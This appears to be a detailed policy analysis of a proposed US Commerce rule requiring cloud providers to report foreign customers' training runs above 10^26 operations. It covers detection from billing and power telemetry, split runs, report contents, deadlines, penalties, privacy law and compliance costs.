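The Internet Infrastructure Coalition criticized the standard in the most detail, arguing that requiring "actual or constructive knowledge" assumes providers can see into customers' work. It wrote that providers cannot monitor what runs on their servers, and that their staff mostly couldn't tell whether a model met the technical conditions. Providers would have to rely on customers to report themselves, which the coalition said Commerce had not allowed for. CCIA and the trade groups that co-signed its letter similarly objected that providers lack access to the information, and CTA doubted that customers would share such sensitive details.

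This objection is much weaker against 772.1 than against a "should know" standard. Under 772.1, a provider that cannot discover a training run and has no warning signs doesn't have knowledge of it, so it breaks no rule by not reporting it. Commerce misses a report, but the provider isn't unfairly penalized. Under "should know", a provider would have to guess how much investigation Commerce would later consider reasonable.

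Commerce could have met most of the criticism by dropping "should know" and keeping the rule against willful avoidance. Requiring actual knowledge without that rule would have been clear and would have spared providers from arguing about probabilities. But providers would have been safest not asking, and the customers with most to hide are the least likely to volunteer the information.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed a test based on facts that providers can observe. A provider would have to report a foreign customer who used a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on the most tightly controlled class of AI chips within a limited period, such as three months, to train a model. The time limit would exclude customers who pass the threshold slowly while doing other things, but also laboratories that train more slowly, such as one that takes 97 days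 to reach 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100s. Because the test includes the words "to train a model", the provider would still have to find out what the chips were for.

BSA wanted to place the duty on customers, since providers can't easily distinguish training from other heavy uses. Customers certainly know more about how they use the service. But Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require the reports from providers, and Commerce would find it much easier to punish an American provider than a laboratory in a country that wouldn't cooperate.

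Under self-certification, the provider would still have to report, but it would rely on information from the customer. Customers reserving more than a certain number of chips would state in writing whether they planned a reportable training run, and would update the statement if their plans changed. A malicious customer would lie, and Voci made the same point about identity checks, which depend on hackers telling the truth about themselves. Requiring the statement would still have some value, because the provider could close the account when it discovered a lie, and Commerce would get the reports it wanted on honest laboratories, which are presumably the majority.

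Providers would want a safe harbor to go with it, a guarantee that the government will not penalize a company that takes specified steps. BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal included one for exporters. To qualify, a company would have had to investigate its red flags, report them to BIS with its explanation, and wait for a reply, which BIS expected to take up to 45 days in most cases. Commenters called the process too long and complicated, and several predicted that few companies would use it.

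That design would make little sense for training reports, because a provider that had to describe its suspicions to Commerce might as well file the report. A better safe harbor would protect a provider that asked every large customer the same written question, asked again when an order grew, kept the answers, and knew of nothing that contradicted those answers. Some providers would do only these required steps, and some customers would split their orders to stay below the size that triggered the question. Commerce could reduce both problems by denying protection to any provider that ignored a warning sign, though providers would then need to know what counted as one.

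## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

A provider that asks a large customer about its plans needs some way to check the answer. It can do this without reading the customer's code or data, because it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and it can measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data they exchange. From these facts, the provider can tell fairly well whether a customer could be training a very large model. It can tell less reliably whether the customer is actually training one, and it often can't tell whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations.

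Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could get information about customers' computing from cloud companies. They concluded from six interviews with providers that many already collect this information to bill customers and keep the machines running. They thought it would probably be enough to establish what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computing the work has used. It would not show what data a model learns from or what the finished model can do.

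### The signals

| Signal | Evidence that the job is training | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and count | Few other jobs need tens of thousands of AI chips | Sets the maximum speed |
| Reservation length | A few months fits a training run, while a public service usually needs chips for longer | With the chip count, sets the maximum total |
| Network layout | Fast links among all the machines suit training | Shows which machines could work on the same run |
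| Utilization | Fairly constant in training, but varies with demand in a public service | Narrows the estimate |
| Power draw | Rises and falls in a regular rhythm | Gives only a rough check |
| Traffic between machines | Regular bursts, with little traffic to the internet | Shows which machines are working together |

Power use in a large training run rises and falls in a regular rhythm because the chips work in steps. Each group of chips processes its own share of the examples, and then all the groups combine their results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle takes about a second and that power use drops by roughly 30 percent while the chips communicate. A model answering the public has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random and overlap.

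A provider can easily check a customer's claim to be serving millions of users by looking at the customer's internet traffic, which providers already meter and sometimes charge for. Traffic inside a single server is less useful for telling training from inference (running a finished model), because both divide work among the server's chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

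What a provider can see also depends on how it rents out the machines. If it rents virtual machines, its own software runs underneath the customer's and may be able to read the chips' activity counters. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider may be unable to read those counters. It still runs the network and can measure how much power the machine uses.

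### An estimate from billing records

A provider can estimate how many operations a training run used by multiplying the chip time by the chips' peak speed and utilization. For example, a foreign laboratory that rents 30,000 H100 chips for 90 days has 64.8 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10^26 operations in that time. Large training runs might achieve 30 to 50 percent of that maximum.

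| Assumed utilization | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The customer crosses the threshold at about 43 percent utilization, and the provider cannot tell from the bill whether it reached that level. Other assumptions matter as much. If the customer spends a fifth of its time on small experiments and failed runs, even 50 percent utilization leaves only 9.2 × 10^25 operations for the main model. If it trains with 8-bit numbers, the peak speed doubles, and 30 percent utilization gives 1.4 × 10^26 operations. It might also be training two models, each well below the threshold.

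Billing records are much better for ruling customers out. Even at the full 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 14 million H100-hours, or $28 million at $2 an hour. A provider can rule out any customer that has rented far fewer hours, unless the customer is also training the model elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the threshold would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. By the calculation above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so 38,000 would be enough. More customers are therefore worth checking than their estimate implies, though the number is still small.

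Measuring utilization would narrow the estimate, but the most convenient measure is misleading. Nvidia's standard utilization counter records the share of time a chip is running anything, so it can show 100 percent while the chip does only 40 percent of the arithmetic it could. More detailed tools can slow the customer's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring system that increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

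A commercial provider could use hardware counters to estimate a customer's utilization more accurately than by assuming a figure. The operators of the Perlmutter supercomputer have collected such counters from real users' jobs. Cankur and Kulkarni (2025) analyzed them in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* and found that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, was the bottleneck in 81 percent of jobs.

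### Telling training from other work

A provider also has to find out whether a heavy user is training a model. Heim and colleagues reported that earlier software had reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing ten types of AI model, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But they warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

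Rahman and Tajdari tested the question more directly. Once a second, they took nine readings from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training. When they tested the classifier on a chip model left out of its training examples, it was still right about over 99 percent of ordinary jobs, so a provider might not have to retrain it for each new generation of chips.

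The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second periods in which no training took place. At that rate, a provider checking a customer who did no training would get about 86 false flags a day. The provider could average out random errors over the whole day, but not errors caused by a job that resembles training, because the classifier would make the same mistake every time.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model's weights. This method would suit bare-metal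 rentals because it doesn't depend on software that the customer controls.

Both experiments were far smaller than a reportable run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, whereas a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands to finish in a few months. Larger runs may be easier to recognize, since their chips have to communicate and stay synchronized. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the training spread over several chips, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence about clusters thousands of times larger.

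Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a whole data center. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of cases with no training run. It needed at least two power readings a second, and with only one the detection rate fell to about a third. A provider that records power once a minute would miss the rhythm completely. All three groups also tested deliberate disguises. Some worked fairly well, but they usually made training slower or less efficient.

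### Where the signals fail

Inference is hardest to distinguish from training when no users are waiting for answers. A company might run a finished model over millions of documents, or use it to write training data for another model. The chips then work steadily for weeks with little internet traffic, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that the chips' power use may follow a cycle like that of training. A provider could easily mistake this work for the training of a large model.

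Reinforcement learning causes the opposite mistake, because generating the model's attempts at a task looks like inference. Suppose a run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 70 percent of them to generate attempts. A classifier that counted only the weight adjustments would put the run at 3.6 × 10^25, far below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and inference will become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge.

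Encryption hides only part of a training run from the provider. In confidential computing, the hardware protects the customer's code and data so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the traffic between chips may also be encrypted. But the provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and how much power they draw, and it can usually measure the volume and timing of the traffic. Encryption mainly hides what the model is learning, and the provider shouldn't be reading that even when it can.

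### Runs split among providers or sites

The laboratory with 30,000 chips could instead rent 7,500 from each of four providers. At 50 percent utilization, each provider would estimate about 2.9 × 10^25 operations and correctly conclude that its own share was below the threshold. The laboratory could also train with one provider for a month and then move the partly trained model to the next.

A customer can fairly easily move a model from one provider to another during training, but using several providers at once is harder because the chips normally combine their results after every step. Newer methods let distant groups of chips do this much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that providers would have trouble detecting a training run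 split between them unless they shared information.

Training runs over the public internet have remained small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest such models took about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Large companies have got further by training across their own data centers. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presented a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centers with less bandwidth between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described how a very large run might use a dozen sites, but predicted that developers would build much bigger single sites first.

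If a customer splits a training run across sites that all belong to one provider, the provider can add up the parts itself. Heim and colleagues considered this relatively easy and thought runs split among rival providers were the real difficulty. They argued that a high threshold would discourage such splitting, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing and a developer would have to find more than ten providers. That is true of a run of 10^27 operations, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 would need only two providers to keep each part below the threshold.

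In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) proposed that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which would add together a customer's jobs if they ran one after another or exchanged a lot of data. They did not test the idea experimentally. They assumed that fewer than ten providers could host jobs that large, and they accepted that the method would fail if the parts of a split training run could train with almost no communication.

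Commerce's proposal had no system for adding up the parts of a training run split among providers. A provider that didn't know about the other parts would have nothing to report, so Commerce would receive no partial figures to combine. Seferis and Fist suggested looking at individual jobs of about 10^24 operations or more. At 40 percent utilization, a job of that size takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Catching split runs would therefore mean collecting information on many customers whose own models were far below the threshold.

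### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons not to want their provider watching what they do. A laboratory's code and training data may be worth far more than the computers it rents, and some of the largest cloud companies develop competing models. Heim and colleagues agreed that requiring providers to inspect code and data would be unacceptable. They noted that providers access customer data without permission only when maintenance or the law requires it.

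Rahman and Tajdari answered the privacy objection by saying that their nine readings record only the physical effects of computing, such as heat and power use, and not the model or its data. That is a good answer for readings taken once a second, but more detailed measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of a neural network and text that users had entered. A provider that recorded power millions of times a second would hold sensitive data, whatever its reason for collecting it.

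To estimate a run's size, though, a provider needs only the number of chips and hours, which it must know to bill the customer. Using those figures to identify possible training runs reveals nothing new about the customer's secrets. Customers could still complain that the provider was using information they had supplied for another purpose. Heim and colleagues thought providers should explain any such monitoring in their terms of service and ensure it complied with privacy law. The objection is strong against reading code, reasonable against very detailed measurements, and weak against counting chip-hours.

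### Asking the customer

Even before the run begins, a customer can tell the provider things that no signal reveals, such as whether it is starting from someone else's model or has already done part of the training elsewhere. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers collect such declarations from large customers, compare them with technical data, and follow up on doubtful cases.

A provider could catch some false or incomplete answers from billing records alone. Suppose the laboratory with 30,000 chips declares one model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens. That training run takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula, only about 10 percent of what the chips could do in 90 days. Few laboratories would pay for so much computing and waste most of it. The customer might also be doing reinforcement learning or training other models, or it might have understated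 the size of the run. The provider could ask the customer to explain the gap without looking at any code.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a more exact check on a single H200. Software learned the chip's usual electric current during declared work (inference and idle time), then flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

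If 30,000 chips each had that false alarm rate, the provider would get about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so it would have to monitor a small sample of chips or combine their readings. The software also needs a recording of every kind of work the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A customer that regularly changed its models might therefore set off alarms until the provider made new recordings. Comparing the declaration with the bill is cruder but costs almost nothing, and the provider could save closer monitoring for customers whose declarations and bills didn't match.

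## Filing the report

A provider would generally have 15 days after learning of a reportable training run to send Commerce a report on the customer and the run. It could take most of the customer's details from its own account records, but it would have to get much of the information about the run from the customer. It would then have to certify that all of the information was true. The report would contain customer records that a 1986 privacy law generally forbids cloud companies to give the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

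### What the report would contain

Under section 7.308(d), as the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted it, the provider would report the foreign customer's:

- name, including every business name it uses
- address and, for an organization, the country whose law governs it
- beneficial owners, including the "ultimate" one
- location when it requested the training
- means and source of payment, such as a card or account number
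- email address and telephone number
- internet addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider would also describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the hardware
- policies for storing the trained weights securely and controlling access to them
- security incidents in the last four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code, or caused "other damages of major concern"

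Commerce garbled the hardware item, which reads "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". It almost certainly meant the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the training run, such as Nvidia's H100. The phrase could also mean the existing AI model the customer started from, but then the word "accelerators" would serve no purpose.

The provider has only some of this information, and nobody can know all of it before training ends.

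| Information | Best source when the report is due | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, contacts, payment | Provider | Nothing |
| Beneficial owners | Customer | Nothing |
| Internet addresses and access times | Provider | Later logins |
| Number of operations | Customer, with a rough check by the provider | The final total |
| Start and completion dates | Customer, though the provider knows the rental dates | The actual completion date |
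| Type of chip | Provider | Nothing |
| Training practices | Customer | Changes during the run |
| Protection of weights | Customer and provider, each for its own systems | Whether the protection will work |
| Past security incidents | Customer and provider, each for its own systems | Breaches not yet discovered |

The last column causes little trouble, because Commerce asked only for estimated operations and anticipated dates. Information that only the customer has is harder to get. The US-China Business Council thought customers were extremely unlikely to share confidential details of their models for a report to the US government. A provider could make answering a condition of renting a large cluster, but Commerce did not say what the provider should do if the customer still refused. Section 7.308(a)(3) requires a response to every item and has no provision for answering "unknown".

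The security items are also unclear about whose policies and incidents they cover. BSA assumed they meant the customer's, and objected that providers generally can't see into customers' systems. If Commerce meant the provider's own systems, the provider could answer easily. Both would be relevant, since a thief could take the weights from the cloud or from the laboratory's own staff. Commerce had a good reason to ask, because an attacker could steal a model from a well-meaning laboratory with poor security. But few foreign companies would willingly tell the US government that someone stole their source code three years ago.

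The report would leave out some of the most useful information. Commerce did not ask for the number of chips or the length of the rental. The provider knows both for certain, and they would help officials check the estimate of operations. Commerce also did not ask what the model was for or whether the customer expected it to be good at hacking, even though hacking ability is part of the definition of a reportable model. The vague item on "training practices" might cover some of this, or officials could ask later.

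The preamble describes a much shorter report than section 7.308(d) does. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, plus "the existence of the training run". It then asked the public what else providers should report, although section 7.308(d) already contained a longer list. Commerce's estimate that a report would take 20 minutes on average also fits the shorter version better.

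Executive Order 14110 required reports to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, but it let Commerce require more. The order therefore allowed the longer list in the binding text, which would normally prevail over the preamble. The shorter list would still have made a better first report, especially with the chip count and rental dates added, because a provider could complete nearly all of it from its own records.

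### Deadlines

Commerce set its deadlines in calendar days:

- A provider files its first report within 15 days.
- It answers a request for more information within 15 days.
- It corrects an inaccurate report within 15 days of learning about the inaccuracy.
- A foreign reseller reports to its US provider within 15 days, and the provider passes that report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

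A first report is due within 15 days of a covered transaction "occurring" or of the provider or reseller having knowledge that it has occurred. Commerce did not specify which date controls. If a customer signs a contract on day 0 and the provider learns about the planned training on day 40, counting from the contract would make the report due on day 15, before the provider knew about the training.

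In this case, it makes more sense to count the 15 days from when the provider learns of the transaction, because section 7.308(a) requires a report only when the provider has knowledge of it. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) also describes the deadline this way.

A provider may also learn of a transaction before it happens. For example, a laboratory might tell a provider in January that it plans to sign a contract in March. The time allowed for reporting should probably run from March, but Commerce's definition of a transaction includes proposed deals, so officials could argue that it runs from January. Earlier reporting would give Commerce more warning, but some reports would cover deals that never happen.

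A customer that rents a cluster for three years might train several reportable models on it. Commerce tied the deadline to the transaction but asked for details of "the training run", so it is unclear whether the second model needs a new report.

A customer may change its plans during training, but the duty to correct a report would apply only if the report was inaccurate when the provider filed it. If a customer doubled the size of its run a month after an accurate first report, section 7.308 would not clearly require a correction. Under section 7.309, however, Commerce would treat a statement as continuing in effect until the person who made it gave notice of a change, so a provider that left the old estimate in place might be making a false statement. An express duty to report major changes would have been clearer, and a short report after training would have given Commerce the final number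 of operations.

The deadlines for resellers conflict. Suppose a laboratory rents chips from a foreign reseller and immediately starts a reportable training run, but tells the reseller that it is using them to serve a chatbot.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory rents the chips and starts training |
| 30 | The US provider's deadline for passing on the reseller's report expires |
| 40 | The reseller learns about the training |
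| 55 | The reseller's report to the provider is due |

The reseller can take until day 55 without breaking any rule. The report is then 25 days late even if the provider forwards it the same day. A report can be late whenever the reseller learns about the run after day 15, because the reseller's 15 days then end after the provider's deadline on day 30.

The proposed text counts the 30 days from the covered transaction, even if the provider learns of the transaction later. Commerce might not penalize a provider for missing a deadline it could not meet, and a court would probably look for a way to excuse the provider. Giving the provider 15 days from receipt of the reseller's report would solve the problem. In the example, the provider would then have until day 70.

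That would also lengthen an already slow process. Even if everyone met the existing deadlines, a laboratory that rented 101,000 H100s from a reseller could reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, before Commerce heard of the run. A report on a direct customer would arrive earlier, by day 15 if the provider knew of the plan from the start. But if officials then took five days to ask a question and the provider took its full 15 days to reply, the answer would arrive on day 35.

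### Certification and follow-up questions

Whoever files a report must certify that it is "true, correct, and complete". Commerce did not add the usual qualification that the statement is true to the best of the person's knowledge. A provider would therefore vouch for the customer's training practices and security history, which it often cannot check.

Section 7.309 also prohibits false or misleading statements and has no explicit requirement about the speaker's state of mind, so a provider that passed on a customer's lie in good faith could arguably face a civil penalty. The provider would be much safer from criminal prosecution, because the general federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison, applies only to knowing and willful falsehoods.

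The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' certifications about whether a model was reportable. It cited a communications rule that lets television distributors rely on certifications from their program suppliers, unless a distributor knows or should know that a certification is false. The same approach would suit the report itself. The provider could certify its own records, attach the customer's signed answers, and state that it knew of nothing that contradicted them.

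After receiving any report, BIS could ask the provider or reseller for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The provider would have to supply all the information requested within 15 days. A follow-up report could itself lead to another request, so there would be no limit on the number of requests.

BSA called this power vague and overbroad, and warned that BIS could use it to demand information that providers don't collect. The objection is fair, since the proposal doesn't limit requests to information the provider already holds. A provider could reasonably argue that a duty to submit information doesn't require it to search a customer's code, but it would have to make that argument under a deadline.

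Some power to ask follow-up questions is still useful, because officials may need to know much more about an obscure company training a hacking model than about a Japanese carmaker. A short first report with limited follow-up questions would also be less intrusive than asking every customer for its security history. Commerce instead proposed a long first report and an open-ended power to ask for more.

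### Reports from foreign resellers

A US provider could supply foreign resellers only if it had made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that they complied with the reporting rules.

If the provider found evidence that a reseller had failed to report, it would notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation and evidence that the reseller had complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence showed the problem remained, the provider would have to suspend service to the reseller until it received "adequate assurances" of future compliance. Failing to do so would itself be a violation.

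Commerce set no deadline for any of these steps, although it gave providers 30 days to end a relationship with a reseller that had not fixed its identity checks. A provider could therefore spend months exchanging letters with a reseller while the unreported training continued. When the provider acted, it would have to suspend the whole reseller, which could cut off service to all of the reseller's customers, not just the laboratory.

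Resellers also have a commercial reason to resist, because the supplier may want the laboratory as a direct customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that resellers' customer lists are valuable and closely guarded, and that sharing them with a supplier could cause significant harm. The coalition was discussing the identity rules, but a training report contains many of the same details.

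Letting resellers file directly with Commerce would protect their customer lists, but Order 14110 required Commerce to route the reports through the US provider. Resellers could still protect the lists by encrypting their reports so that only Commerce could read them. The provider could confirm that a reseller had filed something but couldn't check the contents.

### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is $250,000 before adjustment for inflation. *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), gives the adjusted amount as $377,700. That amount did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 inflation data they needed, according to the White House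 budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

For a $100 million cloud contract, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, twice what the customer paid. The fixed amount would rarely matter, since renting H100s for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least about $28 million, making the maximum $56 million. The fixed amount would apply if the provider had donated the computing, because there would be no payment to double.

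The value of the transaction is less clear in Commerce's example of an American company that invests in a foreign one partly with computing credits. If the investment is worth $1 billion, including $100 million in credits, the maximum penalty could be $2 billion or $200 million. The higher figure seems to follow more directly from the text, because Commerce identified the investment as the covered transaction, but the penalty would then be based partly on money that had nothing to do with training.

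Before imposing a civil penalty, Commerce would have to explain the alleged violation in writing and give the company 30 days to respond. The Secretary would then decide within another 30 days.

A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. In the preamble to the proposed rule, however, Commerce warned that "intentionally or knowingly" violating the rules could lead to criminal penalties. The two standards could give different results for a manager who knew that no report had been filed on time but didn't know that the law required one.

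BSA asked Commerce to drop the criminal penalties, calling them disproportionate when the civil ones were already sufficient. This is a fair point about companies, since the $1 million criminal fine is small compared with a $200 million civil penalty. But prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine for an executive who deliberately hides a customer. Commerce also could not have removed criminal liability by leaving the penalties out of its rule, because IEEPA itself makes it a crime to willfully violate regulations issued under it.

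### The Stored Communications Act

A provider that files a report might also violate the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies that hold people's electronic communications may disclose. Congress passed it in 1986 as part of a wider act on government wiretaps and communications tracing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022).

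The act covers any "remote computing service", which it defines as one that provides computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system. That closely matches Commerce's definition of IaaS. Such a service may not give a government body records or other information about a customer unless an exception applies. The protection extends to foreigners too. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court applied the wider act to a foreign citizen's emails.

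As BSA set out, the government needs different legal documents for different information:

- a subpoena for basic customer records, such as names, addresses, payment details and session times
- a court order for other records that don't reveal the content of communications
- a warrant for content

Most of the customer details in a training report fall into the subpoena category. CDT thought the internet address records might need a court order instead. A subpoena may be enough for a list of login times, which looks like a basic record, but a log of every administrative action reveals much more and may need a court order. The estimated operations and training dates would probably need a court order too. A description of training practices might need a warrant if it revealed the substance of the customer's communications.

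Section 7.308 does not provide for any of these documents. The US-China Business Council and SIIA raised the same conflict, as did the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*. CCIA and other trade groups asked Commerce to consider the training reports separately from the identity checks, partly so that Commerce would have time to resolve the question.

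Commerce's best answer is probably that IEEPA expressly lets the government demand reports on transactions with foreigners. But Salgado and Litt, both former government lawyers, argued that IEEPA, a general law from the 1970s, does not override a later, more specific law about customer records. An executive order or regulation can't override that law either. Congress did not give the later law an exception for national emergencies declared by the president. Its emergency exception covers only imminent danger of death or serious injury, which a planned training run would hardly ever present.

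This is probably the strongest legal objection to the report. A provider would risk a Commerce penalty if it didn't file and a lawsuit from its customer if it did. A company that rents clusters to a few selected laboratories might avoid the conflict by arguing that it doesn't serve "the public", but the largest clouds plainly do.

CDT wanted Commerce to drop section 7.308 or apply it only to companies outside the act. Dropping it seems unnecessary, because the act allows disclosure with the customer's consent. CDT said the consent exception did not apply, which is true if the customer has not consented. A provider could require consent in its contracts for very large clusters, although a court might doubt that the consent was genuine if a federal agency had forced every provider to demand it.

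Under BSA's proposal, foreign customers would report their own computing, and the provider would only check that they had notified the government. This would avoid the conflict more cleanly because the provider would not disclose any records. Alternatively, the provider could tell Commerce that an unnamed foreign customer had begun a reportable run, and Commerce could then seek a subpoena for the name. But even a notice that omitted the name might count as information about a customer, so Commerce would have needed to justify that approach or ask Congress for a new exception.

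### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. For a French company, it would cover the owners' names, an engineer's email address and, in many cases, the internet address from which that engineer logged in, but not the company's name or the number of operations in its training run.

Commerce asked about the GDPR in 2021 and responded to the comments in its 2024 proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had tried to make the regulations consistent with national and international obligations, either because the requested information "is not protected" or because collecting it fell within an exemption, which the bureau did not identify. The 2021 comments concerned only the identity checks.

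Sending personal information to the US government is the hardest part to justify under the GDPR. A legal obligation can justify some processing, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. A provider would therefore need another justification, such as its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the privacy of the engineer whose information it sends. A German reseller would face this problem directly, since it could lose its American supplier if it didn't report.

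CDT also objected that keeping records on all foreign customers for two years after an account closes conflicts with the GDPR's requirement to keep no more personal data than necessary. This objection applies mainly to the identity checks, which cover far more people than the training report. Commerce could remove most of the difficulty with the training report by asking for a company contact instead of every administrator's login history, but the Stored Communications Act would still apply to the remaining information.

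### Confidentiality and what happens to a report

A competitor could learn from a training report which chips a laboratory uses, when its next model will be ready and how it protects the weights. Sections 7.308 to 7.310 do not commit Commerce to keeping this information confidential. Section 7.302 would require providers to limit access to their own records, through encryption and other measures, but it does not bind the government.

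Other laws would give the reports some protection from disclosure. Section 7.102 of the existing supply-chain regulations in part 7 restricted public release of non-public information submitted to Commerce. It appears broad enough to cover training reports, though it also allowed Commerce to share information with other agencies and allied governments for national security purposes. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts confidential business information. Commerce should still have stated how these protections applied, since it was asking foreign companies to trust it with trade secrets.

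Commerce did not require providers to keep the report secret from the customer, whereas American banks may not tell a customer that they have reported suspicious activity. Secrecy would hardly work here, because the provider has to ask the customer for much of the information. A malicious customer would therefore know that Commerce was about to learn of its training run and could cancel the rental or move elsewhere.

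The proposal also sets no procedure for deciding what to do with a report. Commerce expected two employees to spend an average of ten hours reviewing each notification, but it did not say what they would look for or when they would have to finish. The provider would not need approval before training began, and nothing in section 7.308 would let Commerce stop it.

A report might also lead officials to assess the provider under section 7.305 or to review the transaction under the supply-chain regulations. But those regulations mainly address technology supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries, so they are a poor fit for an American cloud that supplies computing to a foreign laboratory. The special measures in section 7.307 could block an account, but they require a link to malicious cyber activity, and a report that a laboratory was training a large model would not establish that link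 by itself.

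## What the reports would cost and what they would achieve

Writing the training reports would have cost very little, because few foreign customers rent enough computing power to reach 10^26 operations. For the same reason, Commerce would have learned little from the reports. At the interim threshold, US clouds would probably have filed no reports in 2024 or 2025 and perhaps one or two in 2026. The larger costs would have come from looking for reportable customers and from losing some of them to foreign clouds.

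### Commerce's cost estimate

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the whole rule, including the identity checks, would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure is based on 25 cloud providers, and the high figure also includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, which buy network capacity and sell it on. Commerce acknowledged that most of these resellers probably don't resell cloud computing.

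The low end of the range also uses a 3 percent discount rate, while the high end uses 7 percent. Using 7 percent for both would raise the low figure to $276,633, so the mismatch hardly matters.

Commerce did not estimate the cost of training reports separately. It combined them with the paperwork that providers would collect from foreign resellers:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
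| Companies doing the work | 6 | 1,378 |
| Manager's hours per company, at $118 | 8 | 40 |
| Lawyer's hours per company, at $157 | 20 | 40 |
| Yearly cost per company | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Total yearly cost | $25,525 | $15.2 million |

Commerce based its count of companies on how many have a foreign reseller. That makes sense for the reseller paperwork but not for the training reports, because a provider without resellers can still rent a cluster directly to a foreign laboratory. The high estimate consists almost entirely of work at telecommunications resellers, few of which could supply thousands of AI chips. The cost of processing training reports is therefore probably much closer to the low estimate.

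Elsewhere in the proposal, Commerce estimated that one training report would take 20 minutes on average, which would cost about $39 at the manager's rate. It allowed the same time for checking a new customer's identity. A company could write 84 reports in the 28 hours of the low estimate, so most of those hours must be for other work. Twenty minutes might be enough to copy a customer's details from an account record, but not to obtain the customer's security history and have a lawyer review the answers.

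Reporting would add little to the cost of a large training run even if Commerce had greatly underestimated the time a report takes. A report that took a lawyer 200 hours, 600 times Commerce's estimate, would cost $31,400. Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization, so the report would add about 0.02 percent.

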